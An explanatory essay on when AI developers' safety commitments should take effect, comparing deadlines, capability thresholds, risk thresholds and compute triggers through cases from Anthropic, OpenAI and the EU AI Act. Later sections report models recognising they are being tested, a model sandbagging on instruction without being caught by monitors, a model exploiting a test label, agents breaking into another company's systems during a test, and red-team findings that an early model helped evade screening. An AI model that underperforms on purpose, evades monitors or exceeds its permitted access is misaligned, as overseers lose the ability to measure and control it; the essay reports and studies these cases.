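Karnofsky looks for threats with a nontrivial chance of doing more than $100 billion of damage. If an unprotected model carried a 1 percent chance of a $100 billion catastrophe each month, *h*, the expected damage per month, would be $1 billion. If the safeguard cost $50 million a month, the developer should accept no more than a 5 percent chance of being late. These figures are illustrative, but the conclusion doesn't depend on their accuracy. Even if the safeguard cost $250 million a month, the acceptable chance would be only 20 percent.

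A planner who thinks the two doubling times are equally likely should therefore use the lower trigger. The higher trigger has a 50 percent chance of leaving the safeguard up to seven months late, at an expected cost of about $7 billion. The lower trigger could make the safeguard ready too early, but that would waste at most 17 months of running costs, or about $860 million.

The company and the public may reach different answers, because the company pays for the safeguard while most of the damage would fall on other people. A company that counted only its own losses might put *h* at a tenth of the true figure and tolerate a 33 percent chance of being late. This is a reason to give someone outside the company a say in where the trigger goes.

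A false alarm can also lead a developer to delay or restrict a useful model. Karnofsky counts the benefits people lose as a result, and thinks they could be large. Losing them for a month could be far worse than paying for a security team for a month, which would raise *k* and with it the acceptable chance of being late.

False alarms can weaken the flood defenses on the Thames. Tide forecasts are never exact, so operators allow for error, and sometimes a closure of the barrier turns out to be unnecessary. Every closure blocks shipping and takes time away from maintenance, so the Environment Agency tries to keep the average below 50 a year. Its plan relies on forecasting every high tide to within 20 centimeters by 2040, and if it can't cut precautionary closures, it may have to raise the walls upstream sooner. Better measurement reduces false alarms without making late responses more likely.

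A developer can also avoid much of the harm from false alarms by deciding separately when to build a safeguard and when to switch it on. The trigger at *L*/18 only starts the building work, which users needn't notice. If a finished safeguard takes one month to switch on, the trigger for switching it on can be as high as *L*/2.2, assuming the same pace and the same three-month tests. A false alarm at *L*/18 then wastes some engineering work but doesn't take a useful product away from anyone.

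### When the dangerous level is unknown or already close

The weakest part of the formula is *L*. Nobody knows its value for most dangers, so subtracting a margin of exactly 18 from it gives another unknown number. Karnofsky wrote in December 2024 that companies had not explained how they arrived at their published capability thresholds, and that analysis of the threats behind such thresholds had not yet produced an in-depth public report.

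In the research project example, the highest trigger (453 hours) is about 50 times the lowest (9 hours). The disagreement about *L* contributes a factor of 12, and the doubling time contributes a factor of only 4.

The definition of survival implies that the planner should use the lowest level that informed people find credible. But someone will often believe that a danger is already here, and a plan that accepted everyone's estimate would require every safeguard immediately. The formula doesn't determine which estimates are credible, so somebody has to judge.

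As a partial remedy, Karnofsky proposes a limit eval, the hardest test of a dangerous ability that anyone could realistically run. In one example, a model has to guide an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as making a chemical or biological weapon. If it succeeds, Karnofsky argues, the developer should assume that it may well have the dangerous ability, since no better test is available. This gives *L* a practical definition. But a model that passes is already at or near the dangerous level, so a limit eval can't trigger a safeguard with a long lead time. The trigger has to be an easier test that models would pass a year or more earlier, and nobody can be sure in advance which test that is.

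For some dangers, a plan can't include any margin, because existing models have already passed the trigger for starting work on a safeguard. If models have a horizon of 40 hours that doubles every 3.6 months, they reach 167 hours in 7.4 months. A safeguard that takes 12 months would be more than four and a half months late even if work began today. The developer would have to shorten the work, hold back the dangerous model for at least that long, or accept a period without protection. A company may find that delay tolerable if its rivals face the same rule, and very hard if they don't.

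Protecting model weights from a determined state may be harder still. If nobody knows how to do it, there is no lead time to put into the formula, and no trigger level can guarantee that the protection will be ready. Under Dewar and colleagues' warning rule, research on such a safeguard can't wait for a signpost. The plan also needs a fallback that the developer already knows how to carry out, such as not training the model.

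## Commitments tied to dates

Nobody knows how capable models must be before most AI dangers begin, so any capability trigger set below that level is partly a guess. A date-based commitment avoids this problem because it is due on a set day regardless of what models can do by then. But choosing the date still requires a forecast, and the commitment doesn't adjust if that forecast is wrong.

### Deadlines, review intervals and expiry dates

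A deadline requires a task to be finished by a set day. If it isn't, everyone can see that the task is late, but nothing else happens unless a law or contract adds a penalty.

A review interval requires a developer to repeat a duty on a schedule. In version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary safety framework, Anthropic (2026) promises to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. In each report, the company must explain what its models can do, how they might cause serious harm and which safeguards are active, and assess the overall risk. Anthropic published the first report with the policy on February 24, 2026, so the second was due by late August.

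An expiry date ends a permission or a rule unless somebody renews it. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the EU's AI Act, includes one. It lets certain bodies that already check product safety also assess high-risk AI systems for 18 months from July 27, 2026. After that they need approval under the AI Act itself, which they can apply for at any time. A company that misses a renewal loses something it wants, which often isn't true of other missed deadlines. A frontier developer could likewise have its permission to run a model internally expire after six months unless a new safety assessment supported renewing it.

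### How many companies kept the Seoul pledge

At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks for measuring and managing severe risks from their models. The UK government announced that the frameworks would appear before the next summit, in France in early 2025. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, took February 10, 2025, as the deadline and published its grades nine days later. Ten of the 16 companies had not fulfilled every part of the pledge, and six received an F.

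Four more companies signed later. By December 2025, 12 of the 20 signatories had published frameworks, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The other eight included all three Chinese signatories, as *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) points out. Also among the eight were IBM, which instead published a summary of its existing governance practices, and Samsung, which published a safety framework for AI that runs on devices, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

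The deadline probably had some effect. Anthropic published the first such framework in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within months. But companies announced more than half of the 12 frameworks in 2025, the year of the deadline, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). New rules may also have contributed, because California law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI began to call for such frameworks that year.

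A company can also meet a deadline with a document that has little substance. Gallagher describes xAI's February 2025 draft as largely placeholders in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. xAI then set itself a deadline of May 10 for the final version and missed it (Çelebi, 2025, *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*). Its fuller framework is dated August 20, 191 days after the Seoul deadline (xAI, 2025).

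Even the finished frameworks commit companies to little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored all 12 against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 percent, with Anthropic's the highest at 34 percent and Cohere's the lowest at 8 percent. Low scores may be natural in such a young field, but a framework that combined the best practices of all 12 companies would have scored 54 percent. Phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" also made it hard for outsiders to tell whether a company had kept its word. The Seoul deadline set the date for publication, but companies could decide most of the content themselves.

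### Europe's postponed deadlines

The European Union's AI Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689*, set four start dates between February 2025 and August 2027. A 2026 amendment, known as the Digital Omnibus, moved several of the later ones.

| Rules | Original start | Current start |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on certain uses of AI | February 2, 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose AI models | August 2, 2025 | Unchanged |
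| Marking AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2026 |
| High-risk uses that the Act lists, such as some biometric systems | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products that EU safety law already covers | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

According to the amendment, the high-risk rules were delayed because the technical standards for how companies should comply were late, as were the national authorities that would enforce the rules. Keeping the original date would have made compliance much more expensive.

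The Council of the EU gave the amendment its final approval on June 29, according to Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published, redefining deadlines*, and it took effect on July 27, six days before the high-risk rules were due to start. Companies that had gambled on a delay saved money that others had spent earlier than necessary to prepare on time. As a result, companies may take the next deadline less seriously.

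CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI* describes the more flexible design that the European Commission first proposed. Duties for the listed uses would have begun six months after the Commission confirmed that standards or guidance were available, and duties for products 12 months after. Even if the standards were still missing, the duties would have begun by December 2, 2027, for the listed uses and by August 2, 2028, for products. Lawmakers kept only these two dates. Companies now know when their duties begin, but the public gets no earlier protection if the standards are ready sooner.

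A start date can also encourage companies to launch products just before it. If a company has lawfully sold one unit of a high-risk system by the relevant date, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. This gives the company a reason to avoid significant design changes, even ones that would make the system safer.

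The postponement did not relieve frontier developers of their main duties under the Act. The law firm Steptoe points out that the amendment didn't suspend rules already in force, including those for general-purpose models.

### What dates do well

Commitments tied to dates come due whether or not anyone can measure AI capabilities reliably. METR's task suite could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours in May 2026, and Epoch AI can rescale its index, but neither problem changes when a report is due. A company also can't delay a deadline by testing its models badly.

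Outsiders can easily check whether somebody has met a deadline. In December 2025, a US executive order gave federal agencies until March 11, 2026, to complete three steps toward limiting state AI laws. Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) reported in April that the agencies had neither completed nor publicly announced any of them. This visibility didn't get the work done, however, and it helps less when one agency's deadline depends on another's work. The same order gave the Federal Communications Commission a further task, but its 90-day deadline would start running only once the Commerce Department had identified the relevant state laws, so the commission couldn't be late while Commerce's work was unfinished.

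The strongest argument for tying commitments to dates is that they still apply when a breakthrough surprises everyone. Alpöge announced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, about nine years earlier than the Metaculus forecast Mowshowitz reports. A safety review scheduled for December 2026 would have followed within weeks, even though nobody had planned for the proof, and the reviewers could have asked what else the same model could do.

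Reviews can also catch harms that the original rules left out. The AI Act requires the EU to keep its list of banned practices under review. The 2026 amendment cites that duty when it bans AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent, which had become widespread since the Act was adopted.

A review can still come too late. If reviews are *c* apart and a breakthrough is equally likely at any time between them, the next review comes *c*/2 after the breakthrough on average and *c* after it at worst. With yearly reviews, the average wait is six months.

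### How a fixed interval changes its meaning

When progress speeds up, more of it happens between reviews held at fixed intervals. The table shows how much the time horizon of the best models grows between reviews, under the older doubling time (*D*) and under the recent one.

| Time between reviews | Growth if *D* = 7 months | Growth if *D* = 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 times | 1.8 times |
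| 6 months | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 12 months | 3.3 times | 10 times |
| 18 months | 5.9 times | 32 times |

At the older pace, models' time horizon grew 3.3-fold between yearly reviews. At the recent pace it grows tenfold, even though the commitment is unchanged. Reviewers would have to meet about every six months to keep the growth between reviews at 3.3-fold. Anthropic's upper limit of six months between reports therefore allows about as much growth as a yearly review used to.

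One remedy is for each review to set the date of the next. A developer that wants no more than one doubling between reviews would use the latest doubling time as the interval, which means 3.6 months instead of seven. This still relies on a forecast, but only a short one. If the doubling time halved immediately after a review, the time horizon would grow fourfold before the next review instead of twofold.

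Reviews can only be so frequent, because good evidence takes time to collect. Anthropic's models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so these tests can no longer show that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't show that the risk is high. The company supported an extensive laboratory trial to learn more, but the results were ambiguous, partly because more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. A quarterly report therefore has to rely on quick tests of the newest model or slow studies of an older one.

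A distant deadline is even more sensitive to the pace of progress. Over two years, models' time horizon grows about 11-fold at the slower pace and about 100-fold at the faster one. Postponing a deadline adds to the problem. If a developer put off a safeguard against AI-assisted hacking by 16 months, as long as the AI Act's delay, models' time horizon would grow fivefold at the slower pace and 22-fold at the faster one. The AI Act's delay itself applies to uses for which time horizon is a poor guide to risk.

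### The Federal Reserve tried a date and a threshold

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, has used both a date and a measured threshold to tell the public how long it expected to hold its main interest rate near zero to support a weak economy. In August 2011, it said that conditions were likely to justify exceptionally low rates "at least through mid-2013" (Federal Reserve, 2011). It later moved the date to late 2014 and then to mid-2015, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fed to tie interest rate to job gains*. The reporter Beckner described wide dissatisfaction with the date even before those extensions, and many members of the Fed's policy committee wanted to replace it with economic conditions.

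The Federal Reserve made the change they wanted in December 2012. It now expected to keep rates near zero at least as long as unemployment stayed above 6.5 percent, provided that forecasts of inflation stayed at or below 2.5 percent and the public's longer-term expectations of inflation remained stable (Federal Reserve, 2012). The committee called these thresholds consistent with its earlier date, and Ben Bernanke, the Fed's chair, said that both pointed to a rate increase in 2015. The date and the thresholds were based on the same forecast, so they would imply different times for a rate increase only if that forecast was wrong.

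Unemployment then fell faster than the Fed had predicted, and by March 2014 it was close to 6.5 percent. All the committee's members agreed to replace the thresholds because unemployment would probably soon fall below that level, according to the minutes in Fox Business' *Excerpt on policy from March 18-19 FOMC minutes*. The new guidance gave no unemployment figure and referred generally to progress toward the Fed's goals for employment and inflation. Janet Yellen, who had succeeded Bernanke, had told lawmakers a month earlier that the unemployment rate alone was not an adequate gauge of the economy, as ThinkAdvisor (2014) reported. She thought many more people could still be brought into work.

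The Fed didn't break a promise by dropping the threshold, because it had said only that it expected not to raise rates before unemployment reached 6.5 percent, not that it would raise them then. The Federal Reserve (2014) also said that its intentions hadn't changed. The calendar date, which many people had disliked, turned out to be a better guide than the threshold, since the Fed first raised rates in December 2015, about six months after its last calendar date and 21 months after it dropped the threshold.

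The episode suggests that replacing a date with a threshold doesn't remove the need for a good forecast. The Fed misjudged how quickly unemployment would fall, and the unemployment rate also proved a poor measure of what the Fed cared about. A developer that ties safeguards to a benchmark runs both risks. It may discover that the benchmark is a poor measure only when models are close to the threshold, when it has the most to gain from changing the rule.

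But the Fed could correct a mistake more quickly, because it can change interest rates at its next meeting, whereas a safeguard can take a year or more to build. The Fed's threshold described how long it would continue a policy, while a safety threshold requires a company to do something new and possibly expensive. AI companies also usually run the tests for whether their own models have crossed a threshold, whereas the Fed doesn't produce the unemployment figures.

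### Which duties suit dates

Dates work best for duties that are useful regardless of what models can do. These include publishing a safety framework, reporting on risk, rehearsing the response to a theft of model weights and re-estimating the doubling time. A company that does them a few months early wastes little. Dates also work well for starting on a safeguard that takes a long time to build, because waiting for a test result may leave too little time to finish it.

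A commitment should state what has to exist by its date, in enough detail that a page of placeholders wouldn't count. Whoever makes the commitment should control the work needed to meet it. The EU could set a date for companies, but it couldn't ensure that the standards would be ready on time. If a duty depends on someone else's work, that party needs its own earlier deadline.

Expiry dates work best for permissions and exemptions, since the people who benefit must then argue for renewal. They are risky for safeguards, because a security rule can lapse if a legislature fails to renew it, perhaps just as models become more dangerous.

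A date is a poor way to decide when a safeguard against a particular danger must start working. If the date were early enough to seem safe, the developer could run the safeguard for years without needing it, and the safeguard would still be late if progress were faster than even the earliest estimate. A date is more useful here as an outer limit, like the one the Commission first proposed for the AI Act. The safeguard would be required once models met a measured condition, or on a fixed day if nobody could tell whether they had.

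## Commitments tied to capability thresholds

A capability threshold requires safeguards once a model shows a specified dangerous ability, whether that happens next month or in ten years. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have built safety frameworks on this idea. They don't need to predict when the ability will appear, but they have to detect it early enough to act.

### From a threat to a decision

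In Karnofsky's weapons example, the threat is that an AI model could take the place of an expert adviser and enable many more people to make and release chemical or biological weapons. A model crosses the threshold when its advice would give those people a substantial chance of success.

The ideal test would have people without relevant expertise try to make and release such a weapon, some with the model's help and some without. Nobody could run this test safely, so the Carnegie Endowment primer describes substitutes. Participants can do equally difficult laboratory work with a harmless organism, though this is slow and expensive. Human experts can play the part of a future model by advising novices over Slack, which shows where novices get stuck and supplies material for quicker tests. The cheapest substitute is a set of questions about chemistry and biology. A model that answers them badly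 probably can't replace an expert, but a good score is only weak evidence that it can, because answering questions is easier than guiding someone through the work.

OpenAI relies mainly on such questions. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares the model with human experts on four tests of laboratory skill. On three of them, the expert score is roughly what the best fifth of experts achieved. On the fourth, which tests unwritten knowledge, it is the score of the experts' most common answers. Because the model refuses some dangerous questions, OpenAI also calculates an upper bound on the model's score by counting every refusal as correct.

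| Test | Questions | Expert score | Astra | Astra, upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Troubleshooting virology experiments | 322 | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Correcting errors in published procedures | 108 | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Unwritten laboratory knowledge | 60 | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Correcting errors in unpublished procedures | 156 | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra's upper-bound score beats the experts on three of the four tests. On the test of unwritten knowledge, it does so only because about 16 refusals count as correct, so the safeguard that causes Astra to refuse has also made its ability harder to measure. OpenAI decided to treat Astra as over the threshold but noted that laboratory studies might change that conclusion.

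The developer then has to show that its safeguards work. It can train the model to refuse, have other AI systems watch for harmful requests, or try to remove the dangerous knowledge. In Karnofsky's scheme, a red team (people whose job is to defeat the safeguards) approves them only if it tries and fails to get past them. The *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) from SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, shows why such testing matters. With OpenAI's separate filters switched off, an early version of the model rarely refused requests for help in evading screening. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied a version that refused them all.

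In the last step, the developer decides whether to release the model, which it can do if the safeguards hold and the weights are secure. If it can't meet both conditions, it will probably have to pause development once there are signs that the threshold is near.

### Thresholds at three companies

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for each ability that the company tracks. The table covers weapons and cyberattacks.

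| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating known threats | Enables an expert to develop "a highly dangerous novel threat vector", or completes the engineering of a biological threat without human intervention |
| Cyberattacks | "Removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack when given only a goal |
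| What becomes due | Strong security during development and safeguards against misuse before release | A halt to development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |

OpenAI still used these levels in November 2026. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's rating of both new models as Critical for cyberattacks and High for biological and chemical weapons.

For weapons, OpenAI compares a model's help with that of the tools available in 2021, so the threshold doesn't rise as each generation of AI becomes ordinary. The cyber thresholds are harder to apply. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, calls the High level vague and the Critical level extremely high. It also objects to High requiring automation, since a model might make human attackers far more effective before it can automate their work.

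Anthropic groups its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-3 mainly addresses people with modest resources and expertise who want chemical or biological weapons. In March 2025, the company added a threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state's weapons program. Anthropic says it revised the threshold for novel weapons in May 2026 "to better track the threat model of concern." The company's revision log up to that month records changes to its thresholds for weapons and AI research, but none for cyberattacks.

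Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. Its 2024 framework included one for weapons advice much like Karnofsky's, according to the Carnegie Endowment, but left the company to choose the matching safeguards case by case. If a model reached a warning level before safeguards were ready, Google DeepMind would pause or take other steps, such as more precise tests.

### The forecasts a threshold still needs

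Safeguards tied to a capability threshold fall due when a model reaches a certain ability, much as London's flood plan ties action to fixed water levels. This seems to work even if the forecast date is wrong, because if progress slows, the safeguards fall due later and nobody has to renegotiate a deadline. But developers still have to predict which abilities will be dangerous, how long the safeguards will take, and whether tests will detect that a model has crossed the threshold.

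OpenAI tracks an ability only if it meets five conditions. The ability must have a plausible path to harm, and the harm must be severe, which means death or grave injury for thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The harm must also be something people couldn't already cause without advanced AI, and it must be immediate or impossible to remedy. Lastly, OpenAI must be able to measure the ability, so a serious danger that it can't measure gets no threshold. In 2025 OpenAI listed deliberate underperformance on tests as a subject for research and set no threshold for it.

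Anthropic's record gives a rough idea of how long safeguards take to build. The company introduced ASL-3 in September 2023, was still building the safeguards in October 2024, and switched them on in May 2025. This took 20 months, including at least seven to finish the safeguards, though Anthropic might have worked faster if it had needed them sooner. It left ASL-4 and higher levels largely undefined because it was hard to specify safeguards for models several generations away. For some dangers at those levels, Anthropic now doubts that one company could build the safeguards, citing RAND's judgment that stopping the most capable states from stealing model weights is "currently not possible."

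The developer also has to predict how far a tested model is from the threshold. Anthropic's first policy called for a safety margin equal to a sixfold increase in scale. If scale means training compute alone, that is 12 to 16 months of growth at the rates Sarma and colleagues give. But in October 2024, Anthropic reported that its methods couldn't predict such a margin with confidence, and that it had relied on rough estimates in one field. The company thought this posed little risk as long as abilities improved fairly smoothly with scale. The margin is therefore least reliable for abilities that appear suddenly, although the developer needs it most for those.

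### Crossing a threshold without proof

Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 because it couldn't rule out that a model had crossed the threshold, though it had not established that any had. The safeguards included classifiers, programs that check what users ask and what the model answers and block dangerous material. OpenAI took similar precautions that summer, when it decided to treat GPT-5 as High for biological and chemical weapons.

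In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that its thresholds had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated." It described itself as being in a "zone of ambiguity" on biological risks, where quick tests can no longer show whether the risk is low or high and slow laboratory trials haven't settled the question.

The result of a slow trial stays useful for longer if it shows danger than if it shows safety. If a model helps novices succeed, its more capable successors probably can too. But at the recent pace, time horizons more than triple during a six-month trial, so a reassuring result applies to a model that the developer may already have replaced. Outside testers have even less time before a release. SecureBio had 18 days between getting access to GPT-6.2 Astra and delivering its final report.

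Precaution solved the problem inside Anthropic, where ASL-3 turned out to be feasible at a reasonable cost. But Anthropic had also hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act. "We can't be sure that this model is safe" is a much weaker argument for action than "this model is dangerous." Precaution will also be harder to justify if the next level of safeguards is far more expensive.

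OpenAI faced the same uncertainty over cyberattacks, with more at stake. It had rated the GPT-5.6 models High but not Critical because, in its tests, they couldn't carry out autonomous attacks on hardened targets from start to finish. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 7, 2026) announced that the company could not rule out the Critical level for its next model, Astra. OpenAI began pausing work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements and extended monitoring to everything Astra did as an agent.

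In a further test, OpenAI's experts had Astra attack a widely used browser without hints. It had a working attack after 29 hours, but the experts found that this version of the browser lacked some of the usual protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. It also broke the defenses of an operating system within 12 hours. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), dated September 1, concluded that Astra was Critical. The company released the model two days later, after delaying parts of its development and release for several weeks to strengthen and test safeguards.

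The evidence that Astra met OpenAI's definition of Critical was mixed. The security company Irregular tested Astra on 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI's definition refers to "many" hardened systems, and in the tests that OpenAI's own experts supervised, Astra broke into two such systems. OpenAI applied the Critical label, but the wording would also have allowed a company to argue that Astra fell short of it.

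### Stating the risk instead of the ability

Some of this ambiguity arises because people care about the chance of serious harm, and a capability is only a stand-in for it. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung compare capability thresholds with risk thresholds, which directly set the maximum acceptable risk. For example, a developer might promise that its model will not raise the probability of a cyberattack causing a given amount of damage by more than a stated number of percentage points.

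Suppose that *n* people a year would try to use a model to make a weapon, that a fraction *e* of them would get past the safeguards, and that each of those would succeed with probability *s*. The expected number of successful attacks a year is

*n* · *e* · *s*.

If the government will accept one attack in 1,000 years, 50 people a year try, and 1 percent get past the safeguards, then *s* can be at most 1 in 500. Without safeguards, the limit falls to 1 in 50,000. The same ability may therefore be acceptable behind strong safeguards but unacceptable in a model whose weights anyone can download. A capability threshold alone doesn't account for this difference, but the safeguards attached to it can.

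But nobody knows these numbers well. If each of the three could be too low by a factor of three, the true risk could be 27 times the estimate. Direct testing won't help much. To show with 95 percent confidence that fewer than 1 novice in 500 would succeed, a laboratory trial would need about 1,500 participants, all of whom failed, compared with about 30 to rule out a 10 percent success rate.

Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using both risk thresholds and capability thresholds. A company would decide how much risk is acceptable, use that to set its capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds for its decisions, though Koessler and colleagues think regulators are better placed than companies to decide how much risk is acceptable.

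OpenAI has done part of this. Its framework defines severe harm and requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of it, but doesn't specify what probability would be low enough. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* similarly finds it very unclear how much assurance would suffice for the safeguards against misuse. Anthropic has moved closer to risk thresholds since February 2026, because its Risk Reports must assess the overall risk from its models as well as their capabilities.

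### When the tests wear out

Critics of capability thresholds point out that tests become too easy. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that OpenAI's models scored 27 percent on a hacking exercise in August 2025 and 76 percent in November. By September 2026, OpenAI had retired both of the benchmarks it had used to identify High cyber ability, and it was considering retiring two of its four tests for High ability in biology.

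A saturated test is still useful if the developer must add safeguards whenever it can't rule out the ability. The developer can no longer use the test to show that a model is safe, so the error leads to unnecessary safeguards rather than missing ones. But old tests can't show when a model is approaching the next threshold, and new ones have their own problems. Astra scored 100 percent on a public test of turning known software flaws into attacks, even at the lowest reasoning setting OpenAI tried. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then used a different published flaw from memory. OpenAI had to build a second test from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended.

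Models may also recognize that they are being tested and behave differently. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra's written reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41 percent of runs at one setting, compared with 28 percent for the older GPT-5.5 at the same setting. At the highest setting, Astra's figure was 51 percent. Mowshowitz reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed even more signs of this awareness.

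Apollo's tests were about honesty and sabotage. The problem is less serious for tests of ability, because a model that recognizes a hacking test and passes it can still hack. Only low scores become doubtful, since the model might be holding back. OpenAI found that Astra, when instructed to, could underperform on purpose without being caught by monitors designed to detect this. The finding shows that Astra could hide an ability, not that it has done so unprompted. For such cases, OpenAI's framework calls for testing methods that overcome the underperformance, or a cautious upper estimate of what the model can do. But if those estimates are cautious enough, almost every capable model will be over the threshold, and the tests will no longer distinguish between models.

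### Thresholds that move and dangers without one

A company can also redefine a threshold as its models approach it. Anthropic changed its security standard in the same month that ASL-3 took effect, shortly before it had to meet the standard. The standard had already excluded highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, and the new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. Anthropic called the revision minor, but a company has the strongest reason to ease a standard just before it has to meet it.

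Sometimes a developer changes the tests for a capability threshold without changing its wording. In 2026, OpenAI replaced two of its three tests for Critical biological ability, for good reasons. In one test, the model had to pick out the protein designs that would bind to a target without knowing how many there were, but some versions of the model worked out from a label in the test software that there was only one. The other test scored DNA designs using a computer model's predictions instead of laboratory results. However, the new pass marks are partly a matter of opinion. OpenAI based three of them on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and said they were difficult to set.

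Whenever a company rewords a threshold, it could publish results under both the old and new wording, and explain any model that would have crossed under the old wording but not the new. OpenAI made this comparison when it changed its tests, publishing Astra's results on the old tests one last time beside the new ones. Astra scored zero on the old protein test, where the pass mark was 30 percent, and 11 percent on the old DNA test, where it was 90 percent. Astra also fell short on all the new tests, so outsiders can see that the change didn't affect the verdict. Freezing a threshold would be a worse solution, because the developer would have to keep using tests it knew were flawed.

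A harder objection is that developers can't write a threshold for a danger they haven't thought of. They can, however, test for general abilities that would make surprises more likely. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a new OpenAI test of whether a model can invent methods in computational biology. OpenAI reasons that scientific creativity could open up dangerous lines of research "that are hard to anticipate." Such a test may show that surprises are becoming more likely, but not which safeguard the developer should build.

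The framework also did not cover a danger that OpenAI could have foreseen. Its Critical threshold concerns what a model can do, but in 2026 OpenAI's own agents broke into another company's systems while taking a hacking test. Astra was not involved. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) concludes that the company needs an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework."

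### What a threshold adds to a trend

A developer that knows only the trend can estimate when models in general will reach a given score, but not which model will first be dangerous. Testing every new model against a threshold helps identify that model. In December 2025, after the jump in hacking scores, OpenAI began planning as though every new model could reach the High level for cyberattacks. It released the first model it treated as High in February 2026. OpenAI prepared in response to the trend, but its assessment of the individual model determined when the safeguards had to apply.

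The move from High to Critical was more abrupt. In 22 challenges based on software like that in OpenAI's own systems, GPT-5.6 Sol broke into one target and Astra broke into ten. A safeguard scheduled on the basis of the earlier results could easily have come too late, whereas a capability threshold applied to Astra as soon as OpenAI tested the model.

This protection is strongest if the developer has to activate safeguards unless it can show that a model is below the threshold. Mistakes then mostly waste money and inconvenience users. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitors, and warns that its checks will sometimes interrupt legitimate users. These drawbacks are modest compared with the harm from a severe cyberattack.

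A threshold can't shorten the time it takes to build a safeguard. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after announcing that the model might be Critical. It could do this so quickly partly because it had been improving its cyber safeguards with every launch since February. If the missing safeguard had needed two years of work, OpenAI would have had to choose, under the same threshold, between delaying the release by two years and breaking its commitment.

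## Commitments triggered by compute, speed of progress or incidents

A developer can apply a capability threshold only after it has a model to test, and even then the tests may be inconclusive. An indicator trigger is based on something else, such as training compute, the pace at which models improve, or an incident. These are often easier to establish than a dangerous capability. But someone still has to predict how closely the indicator will track the danger, and that relationship can weaken over time.

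### Compute thresholds in law

Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must then test the model for serious dangers, reduce them, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and New York's RAISE Act use a threshold ten times higher, 10^26. In California, only frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have to publish a safety framework.

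Compute gives earlier warning than a test can. A developer has to reserve chips before training starts, so months before the model is finished, it knows roughly how much compute training will take. The AI Act uses this lead time by requiring developers to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the Act's compute threshold. A false compute figure would also be hard to hide from an inspector with access to records of chip use.

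Compute is a poor predictor of which abilities a model will have, so any compute threshold includes some harmless models and excludes some dangerous ones. A developer can argue to the Commission that a model above the EU's threshold poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can also designate models below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

A fixed threshold also catches more models every year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that by the end of 2028, between 103 and 306 models will have been trained with more than 10^25 operations, and between 45 and 148 with more than 10^26. These are 90 percent intervals, so the number of regulated models is uncertain by a factor of about three. If training compute grows faster than the paper assumes, the true numbers may be higher. A regulator would then need more staff than planned, but the rule would still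 cover any model above the threshold.

Meanwhile, the largest models far exceed the threshold. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of Claude Mythos, guesses from Anthropic's overall compute supply that training the model took about 10^27 operations. If that is right, a frontier training run already uses about 100 times as much compute as the EU's threshold. With compute growing four- to sixfold a year, it would use 400 to 600 times as much a year later.

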